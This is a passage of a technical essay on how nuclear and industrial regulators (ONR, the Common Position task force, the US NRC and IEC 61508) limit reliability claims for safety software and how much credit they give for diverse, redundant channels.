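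The inspectorate based its 10⁻⁴ figure mainly on the quality of the engineering, not on failure counts, because it thought no form of testing was yet well enough proven to settle a reliability figure. An operator who fell short of the requirements could expect inspectors to question even 10⁻⁴. ONR still gives most weight to engineering evidence and treats statistical tests as support.

### The regulators' Common Position

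Regulators in other countries have worked with ONR on a shared document, usually called the Common Position. The current edition is *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), by the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software. The European Commission's nuclear working groups launched the task force in 1994, and the task force published the first full version in 2000. Its eleven members are regulators and technical organisations from Belgium, Britain, Canada, China, Finland, Germany, South Korea, Spain and Sweden.

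The document is a technical agreement and has no legal force of its own. It does not replace national rules, which may be stricter. The members unanimously support every requirement that uses the word "shall", while "should" marks a practice that most of them support but may not all apply. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission has taken part in meetings since 2009. It publishes the document as a technical reference but does not endorse it for its own regulatory use.

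The members are cautious about reliability figures. If a computer-based system has a reliability target, its developers must state explicitly how reliable the software needs to be. They must also recognise that they can demonstrate this less conclusively than the software's other requirements. ONR cites the 2018 edition among its references for the 10⁻⁴ limit.

The 2026 edition also applies to artificial intelligence, including machine learning, when an operator considers it for a nuclear plant. A learned model in a safety system would therefore have to meet the same requirements as ordinary code, which could be difficult. In 1998 Littlewood and colleagues advised against using neural networks in high-integrity systems because the networks could behave unpredictably and engineers could not readily validate their outputs.

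### What failure-free tests can show

Testing provides a separate reason to be wary of claims below 10⁻⁴. In a statistical test, engineers simulate demands at random, in the proportions in which the plant would produce them, and check the system's response to each. If the system's pfd is p, the chance that it gets through N independent demands without a failure is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN)

For 99% confidence, the engineers choose N so that a system with a pfd of p would have only a 1% chance of passing. Setting e^(−pN) equal to 0.01 gives

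N = ln(100) / p ≈ 4.6 / p

For a pfd of 10⁻⁴, this comes to 46,052 demands without a failure. For 50% confidence, the formula becomes N = ln(2) / p, which gives 6,931 demands.

ONR wants the higher confidence when an operator justifies the safety system itself. It may accept 50% in a probabilistic safety analysis, which estimates the risk from the whole plant and normally uses best estimates throughout. The ATLAS Consortium, technical advisers ONR hired to study how these analyses treat software, points out that one set of tests can serve both purposes. Passing 46,052 tests demonstrates a pfd of 10⁻⁴ with 99% confidence and about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ with 50% confidence.

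The formula also shows how quickly testing becomes impractical. According to Littlewood and colleagues, each simulated demand on the primary protection system at Sizewell B took about five minutes. At that speed, one test rig running continuously would need the following times to reach 99% confidence.

| Target pfd | Failure-free demands | Time on one rig |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 4,605 | 16 days |
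| 10⁻⁴ | 46,052 | 160 days |
| 10⁻⁵ | about 460,000 | 4.4 years |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 4.6 million | 44 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | about 46 million | 438 years |

These times assume that the system passes every test. If it fails one, ONR expects the developer to correct the fault and test the new version.

A hundred rigs would cut the 438 years to a little over four, and faster simulators would help too. But the tests would also have to represent the plant very accurately. Suppose the simulator leaves out an unusual event that makes up one demand in a million, and the program always fails when this event occurs. The system could pass any number of tests and still have a pfd of at least 10⁻⁶, ten times a target of 10⁻⁷. The engineers would also need a reliable way to decide whether each response was right. If they mistook even a few failures for successes, the calculation would no longer hold.

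The demands must also be independent, so the system must start each test in the same state. But aviation engineers told the ATLAS Consortium that treating a program's runs like independent coin tosses is a mistake that leads to exaggerated confidence. If they are right, even 46,052 successes may justify less confidence than the formula implies.

In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made a similar argument about flight software, where the target can be as low as 10⁻⁹ failures an hour. Demonstrating that rate with 99% confidence would take about 4.6 billion failure-free hours of testing, or more than 500,000 years on one machine. They argued that diversity doesn't avoid this problem, because to show that two versions fail independently, engineers would have to observe how often they fail together, which takes just as long as testing the combined system.

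Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached much the same conclusion that year. They calculated that if a program has run for a year without failing, and there is no other evidence about it, it has only about an even chance of getting through another year. A failure-free record of that length is very weak evidence that a program will fail only once in a million years.

Software may nevertheless be that reliable. Littlewood and colleagues mention programs that had run for years on hundreds of aircraft without a failure. But this evidence built up while the aircraft were flying, and a regulator has to decide before a plant starts operating whether it is safe enough.

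### Sizewell B and its hardware backup

The protection at Sizewell B as a whole needed a pfd of 10⁻⁷, a thousand times lower than the limit for one computer-based system. The designers divided the job between a computer-based primary system and a secondary system made from simple hardware. ONR gives the usual split as 10⁻³ for the primary and 10⁻⁴ for the secondary:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

With this split, the primary system's failure probability could be as high as 10⁻³, instead of the original 10⁻⁴. The primary system's four redundant channels all ran the same software, so the plant still needed a different kind of backup.

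The calculation multiplies two pfds, which Knight and Leveson's results are a reason not to do for two programs. The operator argued that it was justified at Sizewell B because the secondary system was simple and had no software. Littlewood and colleagues explain that engineers can have some confidence that a very simple system is free of certain kinds of design fault, such as a mistake in an algorithm. Such a system will still fail sometimes, but mostly because a part has worn out or broken.

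This matters in Littlewood and Miller's formula because the danger comes from demands that are hard for both channels. A broken relay is as likely to fail on an easy demand as on a hard one. If a backup fails only in this way, it has the same chance of failing on every demand, so the covariance in the formula is zero and the operator can multiply the two pfds.

The argument depends on the backup being simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly. It also fails if the two systems share a sensor or a power supply, or if both are built to the same mistaken requirements. A simple backup therefore greatly reduces the uncertainty about joint failure but does not remove it.

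A second computer would have been much harder to justify. Littlewood and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb, based partly on Knight and Leveson's experiment, that diverse software improves the probability of failure on demand (pfd) by little more than a factor of ten. Adding a second computer-based system to one with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ would then give about 10⁻⁵, a hundred times worse than the 10⁻⁷ Sizewell B needed. Multiplying two pfds of 10⁻⁴, as if the systems failed independently, would have given 10⁻⁸.

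### When both systems use computers

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) considers it an open question, despite significant research, whether anyone can show that two complex computer-based systems fail independently. It therefore expects the second line of protection to be a simple hardware system when the plant needs a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁴ and a failure could release large amounts of radioactive material.

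The same concern affected the EPR, the French-designed reactor that EDF is building at Hinkley Point C in England. The original design relied heavily on two computer-based platforms. During the British review, regulators questioned whether these were independent enough, and the designers agreed to add a safety system that doesn't use computers.

As an exception, ONR may allow an operator to use two diverse computer-based systems if the operator can make a special case for them, which ONR assesses on its own merits. Each system must still meet the normal requirements for a computer-based safety system. The same procedure applies to combining a computer-based safety system with a computer-based control system to reach a pfd below 10⁻⁴.

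This arrangement puts the burden of proof on the operator, who has to provide convincing evidence that the two programs won't fail together, or install a backup so that it matters less if they do. An inspector doesn't have to show that the programs share a fault or estimate how often they would fail together.

### Whether the limit is only a convention

The limit of one failure in 10,000 demands is a round number that an inspectorate chose in 1991, and no experiment has shown that the best safety software fails at that rate. The documents that now support the figure are not fully independent of one another. Of the four references ONR cites for it, one is a 1998 report in which Littlewood and colleagues attribute the limit to ONR's predecessor, and another is the Common Position, which ONR helped write.

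At a 2022 workshop described by the ATLAS Consortium, ONR's inspectors said they would question any software figure more precise than a power of ten, because there is no agreed way to calculate one. They also said that if a system's hardware and software each have a pfd of 10⁻³, they treat the whole system as 10⁻³. Strictly, the two figures could add up to almost 2 × 10⁻³, but the uncertainty about the software is much larger than that difference.

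A cautious convention also has drawbacks. A probabilistic safety analysis normally uses best estimates, so a deliberately pessimistic figure for software can make software failures dominate the results. The operator may then spend money on the software and overlook a more serious weakness in the hardware. In response, EDF has used lower figures at some of its older British plants for equipment it has operated for years.

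ONR has partly accepted this objection. It lets operators use a best estimate below 10⁻⁴ in the plant-wide analysis if they can support it, but keeps the limit when they justify the safety system itself. Some inspectors at the workshop worried that operators would use the lower estimates to get weaker safety cases accepted. Operators can also run the analysis several times with different figures for the software, to see how much the plant's estimated risk depends on a number that nobody can measure well.

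One inspector with long experience believed that systems built to a given standard usually achieve the reliability it implies, but added that nobody can know a particular system's reliability until it is in operation. That uncertainty is the best defence of the limit. It would be hard to prove that 10⁻⁴ is a better ceiling than 3 × 10⁻⁵, and a well-built system may do better than either. But even though the evidence for 10⁻⁴ is weak, an operator who wants to claim 10⁻⁸ for a pair of programs still needs evidence about how often they fail together.

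## What nuclear regulators ask for before diverse software earns credit

An operator who can't prove that two programs fail independently may still earn some credit for their differences, but must explain what those differences protect against and what the programs still have in common. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software covers this situation in a chapter of its Common Position. The task force considers total independence extremely hard, and usually impossible, to demonstrate. Its members therefore accept a safety case that allows for some dependence between channels, even if its extent isn't known exactly, provided the plant still carries out the safety function.

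The US regulator instead assumes that the redundant digital channels have already failed together and asks whether the plant would stay safe.

### Stating the purpose and proving each channel

The Common Position requires designers to record why they are using diversity, what kind they have chosen and which hazard it should guard against. If they decide not to use it, they must justify that decision and show how their alternative avoids common cause failure. The stated purpose matters because different kinds of diversity protect against different faults. Using two compilers guards against a bug in one of them, but not against a trip limit that is wrong in the requirements.

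Each channel also has to be good enough by itself. For example, the task force would reject a channel if its specification might be incomplete or ambiguous, or if it could not always take over when the other failed. The task force treats correct design as the main defence against systematic faults and diversity as a secondary one. A developer therefore can't excuse weak evidence about one program by pointing to the other.

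If designers use two diverse software-based systems for functions they first assigned to one, both systems normally belong in the same safety class, so both programs must meet the full requirements for safety software. This removes much of the economic appeal of diversity, because the operator pays for two complete sets of assurance work and gets a modest improvement in the reliability it can claim.

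### One channel on temperature, the other on pressure

The task force requires functional diversity wherever possible. In its example, one system trips the reactor based on temperature and the other based on pressure, using different kinds of sensors in different places.

Suppose a coolant pump slows down and the reactor's temperature and pressure both rise. If the temperature channel's program mishandles certain readings, the pressure channel is unaffected because it never receives them. The teams writing the two programs also have fewer chances to make the same mistake, because they are solving different problems. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, by contrast, the students who forgot about angles of 180 degrees were all working on the same geometry.

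The task force suggests keeping at least one channel very simple. Comparing a temperature with a fixed limit takes little code, so engineers can check it thoroughly even if the other channel needs a complicated calculation.

The plant's physics limits this approach, because both measurements have to respond to the same event in time. If a fault raises the pressure quickly and the temperature slowly, the temperature channel may trip too late, leaving the plant with only one useful channel for that fault. Designers therefore need to check the pairing separately for each type of event.

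Shared software can also undo the benefit. The two channels might run different application programs on the same operating system. If a counter in that operating system overflows after a fixed number of days, and engineers started both channels on the same day, both will stop at about the same time, whatever their sensors are measuring.

Even a rare fault in a shared component can cause most of a system's failures. Suppose the parts of the channels that differ each have a pfd of 10⁻³ and fail independently, so that they fail together on one demand in a million. If the shared operating system stops both channels on one demand in 100,000, the pair's pfd rises to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The operating system then causes ten out of every eleven system failures, so better application programs would hardly help.

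Sensors create the same problem less visibly. A smart sensor contains a small processor that runs its own software, for instance to correct a reading before sending it on. The task force warns that using one type of smart sensor in both the primary and secondary protection systems gives them software in common, and it wants designers to analyse the consequences fully. A temperature sensor and a pressure sensor from the same manufacturer may also share code. An operator could build a backup from simple hardware, as at Sizewell B, and then reintroduce software by fitting smart sensors.

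Many suppliers also sell a general-purpose platform, a set of hardware and basic software on which customers build their own applications. Reusing a platform that assessors have already examined saves work and adds to the platform's operating record. But the task force points out that if a plant runs otherwise independent applications on one platform, a fault in the platform may affect them all.

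### Fifteen practices and the causes they remove

The Common Position lists fifteen practices, and designers must justify a diverse system against them. The table groups the practices by the shared cause each one addresses.

| Shared cause of failure | Practices that address it |
|---|---|
| Both channels depend on the same measurement or function | Functional diversity |
| Both channels inherit one mistake in the requirements | Independent teams to specify, break down and derive the requirements |
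| Programmers make the same mistake | Independent development teams that don't communicate directly; different development methods |
| A language or tool introduces the same fault into both | Different programming languages and notations; different platforms, tools and compilers |
| Both programs run on the same faulty foundation | Different technologies; different operating systems; different hardware |
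| The same conditions reach the same code at the same time | Different allocation of requirements to software; different allocation of software to hardware; different timing and order of execution |
| Testers overlook the same fault in both | Independent teams for verification and validation; different methods of verification and validation |
| The software has too many faults of every kind | Avoiding unnecessary complexity |

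The last practice the task force recommends is to choose the simplest design that meets the safety requirements. This doesn't make the channels different, but the task force includes it because complexity makes faults more likely in every channel, and some ways of forcing diversity, such as requiring an unusual algorithm, can make a program more complicated.

The practices probably vary widely in value. Mixing programming languages brought only a small extra gain in the Online Judge programs. Different timing helped the Tandem computers, but it would not have saved Ariane 5, because both of its units received the same excessive velocity. Independent requirements teams address a cause that separate programmers can't remove, as the Project on Diverse Software found, but both teams still depend on the same understanding of how the reactor behaves.

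The task force calls functional diversity particularly important but does not otherwise rank the practices. It acknowledges that its advice rests mostly on engineering judgement and that finding a firmer scientific basis is a matter for research.

### Accounting for what the channels still share

No real project follows all fifteen practices completely, so the safety case must include a common cause analysis, in which engineers look for modules, algorithms, code and working processes that the channels share. For each one, the task force requires a specific justification of its effect on reliability. If both programs went through the same compiler, for example, the operator has to show with evidence why a compiler fault would not defeat both, or why the remaining risk is acceptable.

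The task force also wants the analysis to extend beyond the two channels to every layer of defence that uses computers. A plant often relies on a control system to keep conditions normal and a protection system to act when control fails, a layered arrangement engineers call defence in depth. If both layers use software, one fault might start an accident and also disable the protection against it.

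If the operator claims very high reliability based on software diversity, the channels must differ in all aspects of the development lifecycle, and any exception should lower the claim. ONR has almost the same rule, and its definition of software diversity also covers the staff involved at every stage. Assessors again have to judge how much to lower the claim. They might have to decide whether a shared compiler matters more than a shared test team, with almost no data on either.

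### The British procedure when there is no reliability data

A British operator who makes a special case for two diverse computer-based systems should follow paragraph 191 of ONR's Safety Assessment Principles, which sets out what a case should include when reliability data is unavailable. ONR applies this paragraph to computer-based safety systems in general because most are too complex for traditional reliability calculations.

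The operator has to examine all the relevant scientific and technical issues, which for two programs would have to include the evidence on joint failure. The operator must also review what regulators have accepted in comparable circumstances. Where warranted, an independent third party assesses the case. ONR gives complex items as an example, so the operator of a software-based protection system would probably need this assessment. The operator also has to review the case periodically as technical knowledge, precedents and good practice develop. A pair of programs that ONR accepts today could need a new justification if later research showed that such programs often fail together.

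Precedent is the weakest of these supports. If another plant has run a similar pair of programs for twenty years but needed them to act only a few times, its record can't show how often the programs would fail together. Precedent mainly shows that an earlier regulator found the argument reasonable.

ONR also wants diversity in the checking, even for a single program. Independent assessors should use different methods from the supplier's wherever they reasonably can, because a test that misses a certain kind of fault will miss it again when repeated. Assessors who use the same general technique as the supplier, such as static analysis (examining code without running it), may be able to make their check different enough by using another tool. If the independent checks uncover many faults, the operator has to correct them, re-examine how the supplier produced the software, and then repeat enough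 of the independent checks to restore confidence.

### Assuming the failure and asking whether the plant copes

When staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review a digital system, they follow *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (Revision 9, 2024). It explains that, apart from a few relatively simple designs, nobody can test a digital system fully or know all the ways it might fail. The applicant therefore assumes that a hidden design defect disables the system's redundant parts together, and works out what happens to the plant, rather than starting with how unlikely such a failure is.

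More important systems need deeper analysis. A reactor trip system always needs a detailed assessment, but a control room chiller needs a less rigorous one because operators have other ways to control the temperature and could shut the plant down if necessary.

In a detailed assessment, the applicant combines the common failure with each accident or disturbance in the plant's safety analysis, such as a loss of outside electrical power. The NRC classes this combination as beyond the design basis, meaning it is so unlikely that designers don't have to plan for it using the usual pessimistic assumptions. Analysts can start from realistic temperatures, pressures and power levels, and can count on equipment that the defect doesn't affect. They don't have to assume that another accident happens at the same time.

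Suppose the outside power fails and a software defect stops the digital trip system from acting. The applicant might show that another system would shut the reactor down anyway. Many plants have equipment for when the normal trip fails, and the NRC accepts this equipment if the same defect can't disable it. The applicant might instead show that operators have enough time to shut the reactor down by hand, or it might install a new diverse system. If none of these options is available, the applicant can try to show that the consequences would still be within acceptable limits.

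The applicant also has to consider defects that make equipment start when it shouldn't. These can be worse than a failure to start. For example, if only half of the emergency cooling starts but the displays show that all of it has, operators may take longer to understand the problem than if none had started.

An advantage of this method is that nobody has to estimate how often the channels fail together. But the applicant still has to consider independence when choosing a backup, because the NRC requires a documented basis for believing that the backup is "unlikely to be subject to the same CCF" (common cause failure). This is fairly easy to show for a simple electrical circuit, but if the backup is another computer, the applicant has to make much the same argument about shared causes as an operator in Europe.

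### From the 1993 policy to the risk-informed option

American regulators were concerned about common failures before protection systems used software. In early 1969 the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for such failures. The policy for digital systems dates from July 1993, when the NRC's commissioners issued a four-point decision, SRM-SECY-93-087. It required a diverse means of protection whenever a common failure could disable a safety function.

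In 2022 the agency's staff asked for more flexibility. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022) argued that the 1993 policy still worked but did not allow for considering how much a particular failure would add to the plant's risk. The Commission approved an expanded policy, SRM-SECY-22-0076, in May 2023.

| Subject | Policy of 1993 | Policy of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
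| Assessment of the design | Assess defence in depth and diversity | The same, in proportion to the system's importance to risk |
| Method | Analyse each common failure with realistic assumptions, for every event in the safety analysis | Use realistic assumptions, a risk-informed approach or both |
| Response to a common failure | Provide a diverse means if the failure could disable a safety function | Show that the failure is reasonably prevented, reasonably mitigated or not significant to risk; otherwise provide a diverse means |
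| Control room | Provide independent and diverse displays and manual controls for critical safety functions | The same, or another approach if the plant design is equally safe |

Under the risk-informed option, Dorman expected applicants to use a bounding assessment, which assumes a deliberately high probability of common failure and calculates how much the plant's risk would rise. If the rise is small even then, the applicant may not need a diverse system. The option does not let applicants multiply small probabilities. They also could not claim that good design had made the common failure of an important system, for example, ten times less likely, because there was too little experience to support such a figure. Dorman added that existing risk models couldn't compare the benefits of different design techniques. The NRC therefore gives no numerical credit for making common failure less likely,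 although British operators can receive limited numerical credit for it.

The edits in the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* show that the Commission made one part of the staff's proposal stricter and relaxed another. The staff had written that an assessment "may" demonstrate that a failure is prevented, mitigated or unimportant to risk, and the Commission changed "may" to "must". The staff had resisted relaxing the requirement for independent displays and controls in control rooms, arguing that without them operators could not take over the most important functions by hand after a digital failure. The Commission kept the requirement but allowed applicants to propose another approach that is equally safe.

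American policy also sets a lower standard for the backup than the Common Position does. In the United States, a diverse system does not have to meet the full standard for safety equipment, as long as it is good enough to work reliably in the conditions of the accident. Regulators who follow the Common Position normally expect two diverse software-based systems to be in the same class. American regulators can accept a lower grade partly because they already assume the main system has failed and are not calculating a very low pfd for the pair.

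### When diversity removes a failure from the analysis

An applicant can avoid the coping analysis by building enough diversity into the digital system itself. Section B.3.1.1 of the NRC guidance gives five criteria for this:

- Each diverse part can carry out every safety function by itself, and the parts differ enough to deal with equipment starting by mistake.
- The parts don't rely on common components, and their equipment and software are not vulnerable to the same common cause failures.
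- They share no resources, such as power supplies, memory or communication modules, whose failure could defeat the safety function. They also share no engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect them all.
- Each part is reliable and available in the plant conditions in which it would have to act.
- Regular checks confirm that each part still works.

If a design meets all five, the reviewer removes the common failure from further consideration. This credit differs from a British claim limit because the applicant either receives it in full or must deal with the failure another way.

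Two programs from different companies might run on different processors, but technicians could use the same maintenance laptop to load new settings into both. A fault in the laptop's software could then put the same wrong trip limit into both channels years after the assessors had approved them.

The criterion about vulnerability to the same failures is harder to apply. The reviewer must confirm that no shared cause can defeat both parts, which is what the applicant set out to show, and the criterion gives no threshold for how different the parts must be. It is straightforward to check for a shared power supply, but much less so to check whether two teams have misunderstood the same demand, which a list of components won't reveal.

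The NRC will also drop a common failure from consideration if testing has found every design defect. The tests must cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the logic and every change between operating modes. Two sensors that each send a 16-bit number can produce about 4.3 billion combinations, without counting the different sequences, so only very simple devices are likely to qualify.

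For less important systems, the NRC accepts a qualitative argument based on the design, the quality of the development process and operating experience. The applicant has to show that a common-cause failure is much less likely than the other failures in the plant's safety analysis, but doesn't have to calculate its probability.

### Classifying and scoring differences

The NRC has supported two attempts to describe diversity more systematically. One, NUREG/CR-6303 (1994), gives a method for finding the parts of a protection system that a common-cause failure could disable and that need more diversity. It distinguishes six attributes of diversity.

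| Attribute | What differs between the channels |
|---|---|
| Design | The technology or general approach, such as analogue and digital circuits |
| Equipment | The manufacturer or model |
| Function | The physical action, such as inserting control rods or injecting a neutron absorber |
| Human | The people who design, build and test the system |
| Signal | The quantity that the sensors measure |
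| Software | The programs, including their algorithms, timing and language |

The temperature and pressure trips count as signal diversity under this scheme, whereas the Common Position calls them functionally diverse. The American distinction is useful because two channels can measure different quantities and still depend on the same control rods. If the rods jam, neither channel can use them to shut the reactor down.

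The later report, the NRC's 2010 *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (NUREG/CR-7007), is an attempt to settle how much diversity is enough. It offers sets of differences that designers can use as a baseline. One strategy combines different technologies, such as analogue and digital equipment. Another uses different kinds of digital technology, such as a microprocessor and a programmable logic chip, and a third uses different designs of the same kind, such as two makes of microprocessor. The report also provides a scoring method that weights the differences between two systems and adds them up.

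A score like this helps engineers compare designs and notice a kind of diversity they have neglected, but it does not measure how often the systems fail together. Two programs could score well for using different languages, processors and manufacturers, and still fail on the same demand because their designers misunderstood it in the same way. To test the method, researchers would need many pairs of systems with known scores and rates of joint failure, but protection systems fail too rarely for them to measure those rates. The NRC warns that nobody has benchmarked the method and that applicants should not rely on it alone to justify their diversity.

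### Whether the American demand is out of date

The US nuclear industry has argued for years that the NRC relies too heavily on diversity. *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations* (Campbell, 2022), a paper for the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, traces the 1993 policy to three concerns of that time. Nuclear plants had little experience with digital systems, and there were few standards for designing them and little guidance on developing their software. Campbell argued that thirty years of work in aviation, chemical processing and other industries had dealt with all three.

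Campbell's evidence on reliability comes mostly from control systems. One utility reported that after installing digital feedwater and turbine controls, the emergency shutdowns associated with them fell by between 74% and 95%. This is a safety benefit, but it is little evidence about joint failures in a protection system. A turbine controller works all the time, so its faults tend to show up quickly, while a protection system may go years before a demand exposes a fault in all its channels.

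The argument about requirements is stronger. Campbell cites research on events at nuclear plants in which mistakes in system requirements were the leading contributing factor. If the main system and its backup follow the same mistaken requirement, both will do the wrong thing and still pass tests based on that requirement. Campbell also points out that a diverse system adds equipment, cost and complexity, and that aviation experts have linked such complexity to errors that led to accidents.

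Campbell instead favors modern hazard analysis, in which engineers work backwards from unsafe outcomes to the design errors that could cause them. In trials, teams given the designs of digital systems found the defects that researchers knew about but had not disclosed. These results support using hazard analysis before building a system, but they don't show that it would find every shared fault in a new design. Campbell accepts that diversity and hazard analysis complement each other.

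The NRC staff conceded part of the case. Dorman agreed that digital design processes and risk analysis methods had matured enough to justify the risk-informed option, and the 2023 policy lets applicants rely on techniques other than diversity if they can show that these are adequate. But the staff did not accept that good development had made common failures too unlikely to consider. An earlier committee, whose findings the American Nuclear Society reported, had also supported the NRC's 1993 position and its view that common software failures are credible. But it wanted the NRC to keep revisiting how it judges whether a design has enough diversity, which remains the weakest part of the guidance.

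In *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025), the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, calls on the NRC to go further by withdrawing the 2023 policy and no longer assuming that digital systems contain common faults. It says this assumption forces operators to seek NRC approval for upgrades they could otherwise make without it, while their old equipment wears out. Under its proposal, an applicant would first assess whether a common failure during an accident is a "credible, realistic risk", judging by the likelihood that regulators accept for other very rare events.

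That test requires an estimate of how likely the common failure is, and the staff had said in 2022 that nobody could yet support such an estimate. In February, the NRC (2026) held a workshop with the institute on this problem, including what operating data could show about which failures are realistic. In March it released two draft volumes titled *Protecting Against Hazards from Common Causes in Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2026). The NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2026) then listed a meeting for 27 April on completing the agency's action plan for the institute's recommendations and on plans for further reform of the rules for digital systems.

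Better data may eventually narrow the disagreement. In June the NRC published *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (Liu and Ma, 2026), a study by two researchers at Idaho National Laboratory. It still describes both common cause failures and the reliability of individual digital components as difficult to assess.

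## How IEC 61508 limits the credit to one level

Many industries outside nuclear power and aviation build their electronic safety systems to IEC 61508 or to a standard derived from it. ONR limits the figure an operator can claim for each system. IEC 61508 also limits how much a designer can gain by combining channels. For systematic faults, the limit is one level on a four-level scale.

### Four levels and their failure bands

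Before the 1980s, engineers built shutdown logic from electromechanical relays. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, recalls that many safety professionals doubted whether the new programmable controllers could safely replace relays, partly because a software fault could stay hidden until particular operating conditions triggered it. Industry developed common rules through the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which published IEC 61508 in 1998 and the current second edition in 2010. The first four of the standard's seven parts are mandatory, and the rest give guidance and calculation methods.

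Engineers analyse the risk from a hazard and then choose a safety integrity level (SIL) for the function that guards against it. Each SIL corresponds to a range of failure probabilities.

| Level | Pfd, for functions needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
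| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

For example, if a pressure vessel needs protection that fails at most twice in a thousand demands, the protection has to meet SIL 2.

Engineers can calculate a pfd for random hardware failures and compare it with the band, but they can't do this for software. In a draft of the next edition, IEC (2025) accepts that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but still lets developers treat the target as achieved if they have met all the standard's requirements. "SIL 3 software" is therefore software developed with the methods for SIL 3, not software with a measured pfd between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³.

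### Rating the parts of a system

The 2010 edition introduced a separate rating, systematic capability (SC), for the elements of a system, such as a sensor, a controller or a program. It runs from SC 1 to SC 4. An SC 2 rating means there is confidence that the manufacturer has controlled the element's systematic faults well enough for a SIL 2 function.

*Systematic Capability for Elements* (Reeve, 2014) gives the example of a temperature transmitter rated SC 2. The rating covers one stated function, measuring from 0 to 100 °C, and holds only if the user installs and maintains the unit as its safety manual directs. In another example, the data sheet for a position sensor includes a warning that nobody has assessed the sensor's digital communications for safety use.

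A manufacturer can earn a rating by following the standard's development process or by showing that the element has proved reliable in use. A separate route covers existing software. The development process is more demanding at higher levels. For example, project management is mandatory at every level, but SIL 1 needs only a basic version, while SIL 4 calls for measures such as validation by people independent of the design. The standard recommends statistical testing only at SIL 3 and SIL 4. In its table of defences against environmental stress, it recommends diverse hardware only at SIL 4.

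### The rule for combining elements

Clause 7.4.3 of Part 2 lets designers treat two elements rated SC N, where N is 1, 2 or 3, as a pair rated SC N+1. The two elements must be sufficiently independent, and a systematic fault in one must not be able to defeat the safety function unless the other also has a systematic fault.

Two copies of one program don't qualify for the extra level, because a single fault disables both. *Systematic Safety Integrity*, a guide from the safety consultancy Kenexis, likewise gives it to diverse devices but not to identical ones. The guide adds that designers might still justify the higher rating for identical devices with stricter measures against systematic faults or a good operating record.

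Adding more elements doesn't raise the rating further. In Reeve's examples, three elements whose lowest rating is SC 2 together reach SC 3, the same as two SC 2 elements. Combining an SC 1 element with an SC 2 element gives only SC 2, so the designer gains nothing over using the SC 2 element alone.

Microchip's *Rationale*, a chipmaker's guidance on the method, explains that an SC N element may count towards a higher rating only once. Otherwise a designer could combine two SC 1 elements into an SC 2 pair, two pairs into an SC 3 group, and two groups into an SC 4 system, earning the highest rating with eight elements that each have the lowest.

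The standard allows more credit for hardware, where each additional fault that a design can tolerate may add a level. Reeve combines three elements whose hardware meets SIL 2, SIL 1 and SIL 2, and whose systematic ratings are SC 2, SC 2 and SC 3. The group still works after two hardware failures, so the hardware rule adds two levels to the best element and allows SIL 4. The rule for systematic faults adds one level to the lowest rating and allows SC 3. The lower result sets the limit, so designers can use the group for functions up to SIL 3.

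### What two SC 2 elements earn

Two sufficiently independent SC 2 elements can earn SC 3, which corresponds to a pfd between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. Multiplying two pfds from the SIL 2 band would instead give a result between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, which is in SIL 4 or beyond the end of the scale.

| Rating of each element | Rating of the pair | Band for the pair's rating | Result of multiplying two figures from the elements' band |
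|---|---|---|---|
| SC 1 | SC 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² |
| SC 2 | SC 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ |
| SC 3 | SC 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ |

The gap between the last two columns widens as the elements improve. At the middle of each range (on a logarithmic scale), the rule gives a pfd about 3 times higher than multiplication does for SC 1 elements, 30 times higher for SC 2 and 300 times higher for SC 3. This fits the evidence from the Online Judge programs, where unreliable programs failed almost independently and reliable ones did not.

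The pair needs more than an SC 3 rating to count as a SIL 3 system. Designers must also show that the hardware tolerates enough faults and that the calculated probability of failure on demand for the whole function, from sensor to valve, is low enough.

### Showing sufficient independence

To show sufficient independence, designers need a common cause failure analysis. It must show that the elements are unlikely to interfere with each other, or to suffer from the same conditions around them, and the likelihood has to be low enough for the SIL of the function. The 2010 text, which Kenexis quotes, suggests several ways to achieve this:

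- using different approaches to reach the same result;
- using different types of equipment;
- avoiding shared parts or services, such as power supplies, whose failure could endanger every element;
- avoiding shared procedures for operation, maintenance and testing.

Part 3 requires a similar analysis for software. As Ashmore and colleagues note, developers who find a credible way for the elements to fail together must take effective measures against it.

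The analysis has to cover how the plant uses the elements as well as how their makers designed them. Two pressure transmitters from different manufacturers can fail together even if they had nothing in common when they left the factory. If they share a narrow pipe, one blockage can disable both, and if a technician calibrates them from the same wrong instruction, they will give the same wrong reading. A manufacturer's certificate therefore can't establish that two elements are independent in a particular plant.

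It is hard to say how much independence is enough. For a SIL 3 function, the likelihood of interference should presumably be well below one in a thousand demands, but IEC accepts that systematic failures generally cannot be quantified. In practice, an assessor has to judge a list of possible shared causes, much as a nuclear inspector does.

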